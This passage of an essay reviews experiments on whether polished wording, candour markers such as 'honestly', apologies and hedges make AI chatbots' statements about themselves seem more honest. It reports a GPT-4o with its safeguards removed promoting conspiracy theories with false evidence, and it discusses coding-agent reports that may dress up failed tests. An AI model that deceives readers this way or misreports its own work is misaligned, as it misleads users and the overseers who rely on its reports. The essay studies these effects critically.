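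Advertisers get a weaker version of this effect by admitting a drawback. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that advertisements with some negative information made their source seem more credible than wholly positive ones did. Outside advertising, messages that raised an opposing argument gained credibility only if they answered it. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, found that a little negative information could make people like a product more if it came after the positive information and they were not thinking hard.

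A speaker can also sound candid without conceding anything. A *candour marker* is wording that announces frankness, such as "honestly", "I have to admit" or a volunteered fault. Hamilton, Vohs and McGill (2014), in *We'll Be Honest, This Won't Be the Best Article You'll Ever Read*, studied phrases that soften bad news in product reviews, including "I'll be honest" and "I don't want to be mean, but". Participants read the same criticism with or without such a phrase. Across five experiments, they found reviewers who used the phrases more credible and more likeable. One experiment was run in Dutch to test whether the effect was specific to English, and another was designed to rule out the added length of the reviews as the explanation. Participants were also willing to pay more for the product when the review included such a phrase.

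The phrases add no facts about the product, so these experiments come close to directly testing Gleick's guess about "honestly". Hamilton and colleagues reasoned that a phrase like "I don't want to be mean" shows that the reviewer finds speaking up unpleasant or socially risky, and that readers give more weight to an opinion expressed despite that discomfort or risk. But the phrases in these experiments came from human reviewers and accompanied criticism, whereas Claude used "honestly" to say that it didn't know something, which offends nobody. Some readers also find candour markers irritating when an AI uses them.

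Volunteering a fault can also be a tactic. In Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005), Kipling Williams, a psychologist who studies courtroom persuasion, described "stealing thunder", in which a defence lawyer reveals the worst evidence against the client before the prosecution can, which weakens its effect. The evidence is real, but the lawyer discloses it only because it was going to come out anyway.

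### What an admission costs

Suppose a programmer tells her manager that she missed a bug last week. She loses some of his goodwill and perhaps part of a bonus. An honest programmer may accept that loss because she wants him to know the state of the code. A colleague who is hiding something worse has more reason to keep quiet, since an admission could prompt the manager to investigate.

For example, if 60 of every 100 honest programmers would volunteer the fault, but only 20 of every 100 dishonest ones would, an admission triples the odds that the programmer is honest. If admitting the fault has no downside, and 60 of every 100 in each group would do it, the manager learns nothing about honesty from the admission, though he may still learn about the bug.

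The size of the admitted fault matters too. A dishonest programmer can admit to a spelling mistake in a comment without risk, and the admission may make the manager less likely to ask about the tests.

A chatbot has no bonus at stake, and in many conversations it will never deal with the user again, so it is hard to see what it loses by admitting a fault. Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer, which responds to complaints but doesn't suffer from them, is a fair comparison. The polished agent in Example B writes as though it were giving up something pleasant. Its developer may lose a customer over the failed tests, but nobody has shown that the agent loses anything.

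### When good writing took effort

The economist Michael Spence made a general version of this argument in 1973. An employer can infer a worker's ability from a signal if it is easier for able workers to send than for others, so that only able workers find it worth the effort. Good letters used to work this way because they took time and skill to write, and a reader could infer that the author had some of both. Language models can now produce such a letter in seconds for anyone who asks.

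In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what happened to one such signal on Freelancer.com, where people apply for one-off coding jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it.

Before language models came into wide use, employers valued tailored proposals highly. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because more tailored proposals had generally taken more effort, and effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job.

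Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. The platform had introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023, and among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without the written signal. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This happened partly because more capable workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when employers had little except price to compare. These percentages are estimates from the simulation, not counts of actual hires after ChatGPT appeared.

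Cui, Dias and Ye also studied Freelancer.com, in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). They agree that AI made cover letters less informative, but found no evidence that it changed overall wages or the rate at which workers and jobs were matched. Both papers could be right, since employers can fill as many jobs as before with less suitable people. Cui and colleagues suggest that other credible signals partly made up for this loss of information, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the platform explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

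Both studies concern ability, not honesty. A tailored proposal was evidence that its author could do the job, but a capable swindler could have written one too. Good writing would signal honesty only if honest people could produce it more easily. That may have been true of some kinds of writing. Someone describing a mistake she made can remember exact details, while a liar has to invent them and keep them consistent. A language model can write a detailed account of a mistake about as easily whether or not it made the mistake. If vivid detail was ever a sign of honesty, it is a weaker one in a chatbot's answer.

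### Example A, phrase by phrase

Claude's answer to Dawkins contains most of these cues. Each would be informative only if something were true of Claude, and a reader can't tell from the answer whether it is.

| What Claude wrote | Cue | What would have to be true of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| "I genuinely don't know with any certainty" | A candour marker and an admission of ignorance | It uses "genuinely" less when it is not being sincere, and would claim to know if it did |
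| It might have no inner life at all | Arguing against its own interest | It wants people to think it conscious, and loses something by raising the doubt |
| The allusion to Nagel and his bat | Competence | It would not have produced the allusion without thinking about whether Nagel's argument applied to it |
| The conversation "has felt… genuinely engaging" | Warmth, with a second candour marker | It can tell an engaging conversation from a dull one, and would have told Dawkins if his was dull |
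| Satisfaction when a poem comes together, as in a Kipling refrain | Specific detail | It could not have given such an example without having had the experience |
| "I honestly can't say" whether this is pleasure | A candour marker and a refusal to overclaim | It looked for an answer, and would have given one if it had found one |

Some of these conditions look false. People describe their pleasure in a good refrain in many books and essays, so a language model can write about that pleasure without having felt it. The allusion to Nagel is even weaker evidence, because Dawkins had already used Nagel's wording in his question.

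Claude's doubt about having an inner life is the most persuasive cue if Claude, like the criminal who argued for more police, is speaking against its own interest. But Anthropic asks Claude to remain uncertain on this point, so Claude would probably express the doubt whether or not it had an inner life, and it wouldn't be going against its interest in either case.

Researchers could partly test the claim that the conversation was engaging by giving Claude a hundred conversations, half of them deliberately tedious, and asking the same question at the end of each. If Claude called all of them engaging, its answer to Dawkins would not be evidence that his conversation was interesting. If it called only the interesting ones engaging, the answer would be some evidence about the conversation, though not necessarily about Claude's feelings.

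## What experiments with chatbots have found

A direct test of Gleick's guess would vary only the polish of a self-statement and measure how honest readers found it. Most experiments with chatbots do only part of this. Many use answers about medicine or history instead of self-statements. Most measure trust or credibility, which also depend on how competent the chatbot seems. An engineer may distrust the report in Example B because she thinks the agent is careless, without suspecting it of deceiving her.

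### Chatty wording and false health advice

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people believe a chatbot that is wrong. As McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the researchers told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The answers were in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants then rated the chatbot's credibility.

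Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that this is because a conversational manner weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's own question. McVerry reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so we can't compare it with the effects of repetition or print colour.

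Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the style did harm by making people more willing to believe anything the chatbot told them, true or false, or by making them worse at telling false answers from true ones. An experimenter would need to test true and false answers in both styles to find out. The difference matters in practice, because a reader who has only become too trusting can correct for it by demanding more evidence for every answer, while one who can no longer tell good answers from bad has to check each of them.

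A conversational style also differs somewhat from polish. A chatty answer may address the reader as "you" or express concern for her health, yet be less elegant than a sentence from a good textbook. The result could therefore owe as much to friendliness as to phrasing.

Liao and Sundar also tested different ways of getting people to check information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, or could click one if they chose, and the rest had no way to verify anything. Nearly half of those for whom the button was optional clicked it. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button.

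The icon's failure fits with the research on repetition, in which a general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. The optional button is harder to interpret, because people who already doubted the chatbot were probably more likely to click, so the clickers would have trusted it less than the others did even if clicking changed nobody's mind. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone who had it was required to click, but McVerry does not give separate results for it.

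A company that wants its engineers to check reports like Example B could link to the logs under each one. If Liao and Sundar's result carries over, the link will protect only the engineers who open it.

### Statements about an inner life

*Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is the research closest to Example A. It used 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features. One was fluency, which they defined as sophisticated language that suits the situation, including metaphors, humour and casual speech. Fluency in this sense is close to polish and different from processing fluency. The other features were self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality (expressing feelings of its own),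 knowledge, unexpectedness and the expression of a distinct point of view.

The team then asked 123 people in South Korea, who knew that an AI had written the passages, to rate how strongly each one gave the impression of consciousness. For each person, the researchers fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the person's 99 ratings from the passages' scores on the eight features. These equations predicted ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people.

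Self-reflection, in which the AI examined its own states, reliably predicted the ratings of 39 of those 82 people. Emotion that the AI expressed as its own did so for 35. Both tended to make the AI seem more conscious. Reciting facts was a reliable predictor for 39 people and tended to make it seem less conscious. Empathy with the user's feelings made little difference.

Fluency affected readers differently. Kang and colleagues sorted respondents by which features influenced them and found seven groups. Fluent wording made the AI seem less conscious to one group and more conscious to another, which also gave the AI lower ratings when it displayed knowledge. Researchers who looked only at the average could therefore conclude that polish has no effect, because these opposite reactions can cancel out. Two small panels of readers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same wording.

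The seven groups are tentative because the method sorts people into groups whether or not distinct types exist, and the team did not repeat the exercise on a new sample.

There is a more basic problem, which is that nobody edited the passages to make them more or less fluent. Fluency came mixed with everything else a passage contained. A passage with a striking metaphor may also be one in which Claude describes its feelings, and a regression can separate the two only if they don't occur together too often. The team checked for this with a standard measure, the variance inflation factor:

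VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one feature that the other seven features predict. All eight features had values below 10. But a value of 10 corresponds to an R² of 0.9, so a fluency score would pass this check even if the other features predicted almost 90% of its variation. The scores may also be unreliable, because the paper describes raters reaching consensus when they differed by more than four points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

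Example A has both of the features that most raised perceived consciousness. Claude reflects on whether it has an inner life, and it reports that the conversation has felt engaging. Both features are part of what the answer claims, so they would remain if it were reworded. "I don't know whether I have an inner life" is self-reflection even when stated flatly. If Dawkins reacted as these respondents did, the claims may have moved him more than "genuinely" and "honestly" did, and a dull restatement might have affected him nearly as much. That is evidence against Gleick's guess, but not decisive evidence, because Dawkins was one reader and the respondents disagreed with one another.

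Respondents who knew more about language models rated Claude 3 Opus as more likely to be conscious (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who used chatbots more often (0.31). Only 11 of the 123 chose the lowest rating. The correlations don't support the assumption that only novices are impressed, but they also don't show that using chatbots causes belief in their consciousness, because people who like the idea may use them more.

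Perceived consciousness is also a different judgement from perceived honesty. A reader can think that a chatbot is conscious and that it is lying.

### Apologies

Apologies are statements that chatbots often make about themselves. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 participants conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In each conversation, the chatbot made one of three mistakes: it gave the wrong time for a reservation, suggested nursing or teaching to Alice when she had said she liked problem-solving, or cited an article that did not exist. For each mistake, participants compared three kinds of apology two at a time and chose the one they preferred from each pair, making nine choices in all.

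The rote apology was simply "I'm sorry." The explanatory apology added a cause, for example that the chatbot had not accounted for a time zone difference. The empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described the trouble the mistake might have caused. The same correction followed each one, so participants weren't choosing between better and worse corrections.

| Mistake | Most preferred | Least preferred | Differences too large to put down to chance |
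|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory | Rote | All three pairs |
| Gender-biased career advice | Empathic | Rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory | Rote | None |

Across all the situations together, people preferred explanations to empathy and empathy to a bare "I'm sorry".

Some of the reasons participants gave for their choices also concerned sincerity. About a quarter of those who chose an empathic apology mentioned its sincere and warm style. Some who rejected one found it insincere, performative or grovelling, though fewer than 4% gave each of these reasons. Of those who rejected an explanatory apology, 12% thought the chatbot was making excuses or shifting blame, and about 6% found the apology insincere and generic. When the chatbot attributed its sexist career advice to biases in its training data, some participants thought it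 was trying to avoid responsibility.

Few participants thought a chatbot could feel sorry. When the researchers asked about chatbots in general, about two-thirds stressed that they lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness. Participants who credited chatbots with less ability to think, feel and tell right from wrong were more likely to prefer the empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that warmth makes up for the mind that these users think is missing. Mallory's account offers another explanation, since a theatregoer can prefer the more moving speech without believing that the actor is in pain. On either explanation, people who call an apology "sincere" may be praising how well it is performed.

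The experiment does not isolate polish, because the apologies also differed in content and length. "I didn't account for the time zone difference" is longer than "I'm sorry" and makes a claim about what went wrong inside the system. People who choose an apology are also not necessarily judging it more honest, since an apology can affect one judgement more than another. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier robot experiment in which an apology restored how likeable the machine seemed but did less for how intelligent it seemed.

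### Hedges and length

Claude hedged in the first person throughout Example A. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this kind of hedge in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they relied less on the engine's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

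A hedge can lower readers' belief in an answer but may still raise their opinion of whoever gave it. In a 2025 student experiment at Aalborg University, 24 participants generally rated a chatbot's answers as more credible when it sounded confident, and more often chose it as their main source. But one participant remarked that the chatbot "felt honest" when it said it wasn't sure, and another lost trust immediately when it was too assertive. These are individual comments from a very small experiment, but they suggest that belief in an answer and perceived honesty can move in opposite directions. If so, a researcher who measured only belief would record only the hedge's negative effect.

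In a medical answer, the hedge weakens some other claim, such as the name of a drug. Claude's answer to Dawkins contained little except the hedge. Claude made no firm claim about its inner life for the hedge to weaken, so it might have seemed more honest without losing anything. Kim and colleagues' experiment could not have detected this because its questions all had medical answers.

The length of an explanation can also affect how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations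 to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates improved.

This complicates the study of polish, because polished statements are often longer. The plain report in Example B has seven words and the polished one has 23. If readers thought the polished one more honest, the reason might be its phrasing or its 16 extra words. An experimenter would have to rule out length, as Hamilton and colleagues did, perhaps by adding a third report that is dull but about as long as the polished one, such as "This message is to inform you of the results of the test run that took place: I ran all the tests, and two failed."

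### Warmth and competence

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied live conversations instead of prepared texts. The 115 participants, averaging about 21 years old, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. They talked about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, hidden instructions specified how warm and how competent the chatbot should be. For the other 57, the instructions specified how much cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) it should show. Each trait had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level.

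Participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they trusted the AI and how human-like it seemed. The table shows how much the average rating changed when a trait went from its minimal to its maximal level.

| Trait | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No detectable change |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No detectable change | +0.49 |

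Nearly all of these gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Going from medium to maximal warmth made no detectable difference to trust. Most commercial chatbots are already fairly warm, so making them warmer may add little trust.

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, but it is the trait least related to polish. A chatbot instructed to be minimally competent probably gave worse answers, and users were right to trust it less. Warmth is closer to style. Kadambi and colleagues described it in the instructions as associated with friendliness, kindness, trustworthiness and sincerity, so they were in effect telling the chatbot to seem sincere. Warmth raised trust by about half a point, but the chatbot wrote new answers in every exchange, so a warm answer about a user's relationship may have contained different advice from a cold one.

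Each trait also affected ratings of the other. Participants rated the chatbot 0.86 points warmer when its competence went from minimal to maximal, and 0.40 points more competent when its warmth did the same. The answers may really have differed in both respects, or participants may have formed a general impression of the chatbot and used it to rate both traits. Similarly, if researchers ask only how honest a chatbot was, a polished answer may score well because it seemed clever. Asking about competence separately would help distinguish perceived honesty from perceived competence.

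The paper also suggests that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but its analysis does not support this. The interaction between the two traits was not statistically significant.

The subject of the conversation changed how human the chatbot seemed but not how much people trusted it. In the warmth and competence half of the experiment, participants who discussed relationships or healthy living rated its human-likeness 4.09 on average, compared with 3.32 among those who discussed history or biology. Dawkins's conversation about poetry, his novel and what it is like to be Claude was closer to the personal topics.

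In an online experiment reported in *Can you imagine*, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025) found that invented answers reduced users' satisfaction with a chatbot's service less when users perceived the chatbot as more human. Satisfaction is very different from perceived honesty, but a user who is still satisfied after a false answer may have less reason to start checking the chatbot's answers.

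### Two large studies that test something else

In two large experiments from 2026, people believed false things that a fluent AI system told them. Neither experiment varied the wording while keeping the claims the same, so neither shows whether the fluency made people believe them.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. Some participants could consult an AI model, which the researchers had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time with access to it.

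A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI, and with no money at stake, participants were correct 28% of the time and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. With AI, they were correct 10% of the time and their confidence was about 76. Paying ten cents for each correct answer and charging ten cents for each wrong one made people consult the AI a little less and improved their accuracy, but did not restore their willingness to say "I don't know". When the AI's suggestion appeared automatically, people almost never declined to answer.

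Marcoccia and colleagues compared having an AI answer with having none, so although they describe AI answers as fluent, their result doesn't show whether fluency made a difference. A participant who doesn't know what colour the uniform was can write down "blue" after seeing it in the answer, however badly the AI phrases it. To test polish, the researchers would have had to give one group elegant wrong answers and another group clumsy wrong ones. Still, if having an answer available can have such a large effect, the effect of phrasing may be small by comparison.

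In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions.

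The groups differed in which side the model took, and therefore in the facts and arguments it offered. In a further experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed roughly the same. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were plainly false dropped from 23% to 6%. The result suggests that much of the persuasion came from made-up evidence, since the model was presumably just as articulate under the new instruction. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research that also attributes the persuasiveness of language models to the amount of relevant evidence they supply.

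One of their secondary measures is closer to a rating of honesty. After the conversation, participants rated the AI from −2 ("unbiased") to 2 ("biased"). In the first experiment, the model that promoted conspiracy theories scored 0.14 and the one that argued against them scored 0.19, a difference well within chance. Yet the researchers' automated fact-checking classed 27% of the first model's claims as false, compared with 12% of the second's. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after hearing them. So people who talked to the less truthful model did not notice anything wrong with it. This is evidence that people are poor at judging an AI's honesty from a conversation, though it doesn't show whether the AI's style misled them.

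### The combination that is still missing

None of these experiments varied only the polish of an AI system's statements about itself and measured perceived honesty. Kang and colleagues used passages in which an AI described itself, but they did not edit the wording, and they asked about consciousness rather than honesty. Ashktorab and colleagues wrote the apologies for their experiment, but the content differed between kinds of apology. Liao and Sundar varied the chatbot's manner, but its answers were about health rather than itself.

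The closest study to the missing experiment is Hamilton and colleagues' work on "I'll be honest" in product reviews. Someone could repeat it with a coding agent as the speaker, using both versions of Example B and the long, dull one. Existing results don't settle which version readers would trust most. The health experiment suggests readers would favour the friendlier wording, but respondents in South Korea were split over fluent writing, and some of them would probably have trusted the agent less for mentioning the green tick.

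## When polish makes readers suspicious

Polish can also make readers trust a statement less. An evaluator who marks down every polished answer, assuming that polish always helps, may be unfair to honest ones. The evidence comes from research on pompous prose, AI-written messages and AI art, and from users who are tired of hearing a chatbot call itself honest.

### Needlessly long words

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To see whether this works, he took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced only every third such word. Students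 decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the full versions −2.1.

The altered essays may have been worse because a thesaurus often supplies clumsy synonyms. Oppenheimer therefore did the reverse, replacing long words with short ones in a sociology dissertation abstract. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 on a seven-point scale for the simplified version, compared with 4.26 for the original.

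These were small experiments, and one result is weaker than the paper claims. The test statistic for the admissions essays, F(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, not below 0.05. The results fit the research on ease of reading, because long words make prose harder to read. They concern judgments of intelligence, not honesty. The polished report in Example B would probably avoid this penalty because it uses mostly short words.

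Oppenheimer's last experiment bears more directly on chatbots, though it had only 27 students. He printed some copies of an essay with low toner, which left the text faint and streaky. Readers of these copies could see why the text was hard to read, and they rated the author as more intelligent than readers of a clean copy did (5.0 against 4.0). He concluded that they had noticed the toner was irrelevant to the author's intelligence and overcorrected for it. His earlier experiments had found that people also overcorrect for ease. People usually judge how common a surname is by how easily it comes to mind, but they tended to rate a surname as rarer when a famous person had it. Readers who know that developers train chatbots to write smoothly also have an obvious explanation for a smooth answer, and might overcorrect in the same way.

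### Learning that an AI wrote it

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of persuasive, interpersonal, reflective, descriptive, exploratory and imaginative texts. The researchers then told the participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the writer again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and the percentages were arbitrary.

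Trust in the author fell further as the stated percentage rose, and it fell most for interpersonal writing, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. But readers' opinion of the author's competence fell less for these texts than for descriptive ones, such as encyclopedia entries. Readers could apparently still think that someone wrote well while doubting that they meant it. One reader said that even a little AI help with an apology letter made them question its sincerity.

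The wording stayed the same between the two ratings, but readers complained of a mechanical or unnatural style in 132 of their 929 comments about the ratings. Some may have noticed the style on first reading, while others probably read the same sentences less charitably once they knew about the AI writing. When the researchers said that a text contained no AI writing, some readers thought more highly of its author. One called a report's author "sincere", though GPT-4o had written the report.

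Other researchers have found similar penalties. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests this happens because people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. For example, a warm apology normally suggests that the sender is a warm person, but less strongly if AI may have helped write it.

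None of this directly tests the effect of polish. The disclosure experiments keep the wording the same and change what readers know about the author. Readers may trust AI writing less whether it is plain or polished. To find out, researchers would have to show people plain and polished versions of the same text, each with and without an AI label.

### When nobody mentions AI

Outside experiments, AI-written messages are rarely labelled. News stories about people being "blissfully ignorant" of AI writing trace back to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025). Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a job application or a thank-you note to a friend. ChatGPT wrote all the emails. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

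| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin rated Alex about as highly as those who believed that Alex had written it. Merely raising the possibility of AI lowered the score, but not by much. Zhu and Molnar treated the score in the uncertain group as a weighted average of the scores in the two groups that knew the answer. The weight, p, is then the probability that an uncertain reader gives to AI authorship:

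p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.20

So even readers who had just considered the possibility seemed to think there was only about a one in five chance that AI had written the email. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment with 654 people showed the same pattern seven months later. Readers penalised disclosed AI use because they thought the sender had made less mental effort and the message reflected the sender's feelings less accurately.

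In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested the common case in which a person drafts something and AI refines it. They had two models rewrite six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, then showed 214 people a mixture of originals and rewrites without mentioning AI. The rewrites scored only 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they later asked people which posts AI had altered, 49% of the answers were right, 38% were wrong and the rest were "don't know".

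Participants who later said they had judged the posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the rewritten posts lower than the originals, while those who said they hadn't done this rated them slightly higher. The correlation was weak, at −0.18 for trustworthiness, and accounts for only about 3% of the variation. It also doesn't show that suspicion lowered anyone's ratings, because Joos and colleagues did not vary suspicion. They asked about it only after participants had tried to identify the AI posts, which may have influenced the answers.

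People who do look for signs of AI often look for the wrong ones. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge whether dating profiles and other self-descriptions were written by a human or a language model. In the main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped. They took long words and grammatical mistakes as signs of AI, although both were more common in human writing. They also associated family topics and the first person with human authors, but neither feature distinguished human writing from AI writing.

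Jakesch and colleagues then selected AI-written profiles with the features that people associate with humans. Readers judged these to be human 66% of the time, compared with 52% for profiles that humans had written. The models are now old and the telling features have probably changed, but a reader who marks down whatever "sounds like AI" will still penalise some human writers and miss text from a model whose developer has removed the familiar signs.

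### Too perfect

Research on art suggests that people distinguish between work that moves them and work that merely looks flawless. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an earlier experiment with poems and an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. Some participants had explained their verdicts, and the researchers searched these explanations for phrases such as "too perfect", "too clean" and "too smooth". Explanations with such phrases accompanied an "AI" verdict 72% of the time for pictures and 81% for poems, compared with 50% and 47% across all explanations.

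Such phrases appeared in only 1.4% of the explanations for pictures and fewer than 40 of those for poems. The choice of phrases also favours this result, because "too perfect" is already a complaint. Someone who admired a picture's polish and thought a human had painted it would have used other words.

When people praised a work's beauty, emotion or meaning, they usually judged it human. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their favourite, after accounting for how human the picture looked to everyone and how often that person answered "human". This may be because people who feel moved by a work infer that a mind made it, though they may also enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it.

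Readers could react either way to a chatbot's well-phrased answer. An engineer who finds the green-tick sentence in Example B too neat may suspect a stock line. Dawkins enjoyed Claude's sonnets and may have taken his enjoyment as evidence of a mind. But the art study was about who made a work, and a reader who correctly identifies an AI author still has to judge whether the AI is honest.

### How "honestly" wears out

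In September 2026, Anthropic published new standing instructions that tell its chatbot, Claude, to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because they "come off as disingenuous". *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) shows that this line was not in the previous version. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes it as a response to a common complaint. Some users complain that such words tell them nothing, and others suspect that Claude uses them to pass off poor work.

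Between people, "honestly" can be informative because speakers tend to save it for moments when frankness is awkward. Someone might say, "Honestly, I preferred your first draft", but probably wouldn't say, "Honestly, the meeting is at three." A chatbot that uses the word in routine answers removes that contrast. Suppose a coding agent writes "honestly" in 50 reports, and an engineer finds from the logs that ten of them were wrong. Because the word appeared in right and wrong reports alike, it gives her no reason to trust the next one, and it may start to remind her of the ten errors.

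The first time she sees the word, she may think the agent chose it because it had something difficult to admit, but by the fiftieth she will probably attribute it to training. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, phrases like "I'll be honest" made reviewers more credible, but those readers had not seen the same reviewer use the same phrase 50 times.

Dawkins published Claude's answer to him four months before the new instructions. It contains two of the three words and uses "genuinely" twice. Gleick's sarcastic "Honestly!" suggests that the word put him off, even though he guessed that it had won Dawkins over. Such words could have opposite effects depending on whether a reader finds them fresh or is sick of them.

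The complaints don't show how many users feel this way, because people who don't mind the word "honestly" have little reason to write about it. Removing the word doesn't make Claude more honest. If a newer Claude model leaves it out, the model may only be following the instruction.

### What might decide the direction

Knowing that the speaker is an AI doesn't seem to be enough to make readers suspicious of polish. Participants in Liao and Sundar's health experiment knew they were using an AI assistant but still found its false answers more credible when it was chattier. Disclosure may lower trust in an AI's statements overall while leaving polished ones more persuasive than plain ones.

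The kind of message probably matters more. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, readers cared most about AI involvement where they expected personal feeling. Example A is that kind of message, so readers may be quicker to find its warmth insincere than to object to a polished phrase in a test report. But an engineer may find any ornament out of place in a test report. No study has compared the two cases.

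General familiarity with AI does not appear to make people more suspicious. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. Molnar, in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, reports that frequent AI users penalised disclosed AI writing slightly less than others did, and were no more likely to suspect AI use when nobody mentioned it. But someone can use AI every day without learning one model's verbal habits, and people who object to "honestly" are complaining about those habits.

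Polish may therefore plausibly backfire when readers recognise a phrase as a habit, but the evidence is thin. In the LinkedIn study, participants flagged 49% of Claude's rewritten posts as AI-altered, compared with 37% of those by Google's Gemma, yet they rated Claude's as more trustworthy. They also flagged posts more often when the models were asked not to sound like AI (45%) than when they were asked simply to refine the post (39%). A recognisable style may do little harm until a reader is tired of it or has seen it accompany a false claim.

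### When the AI speaks for itself

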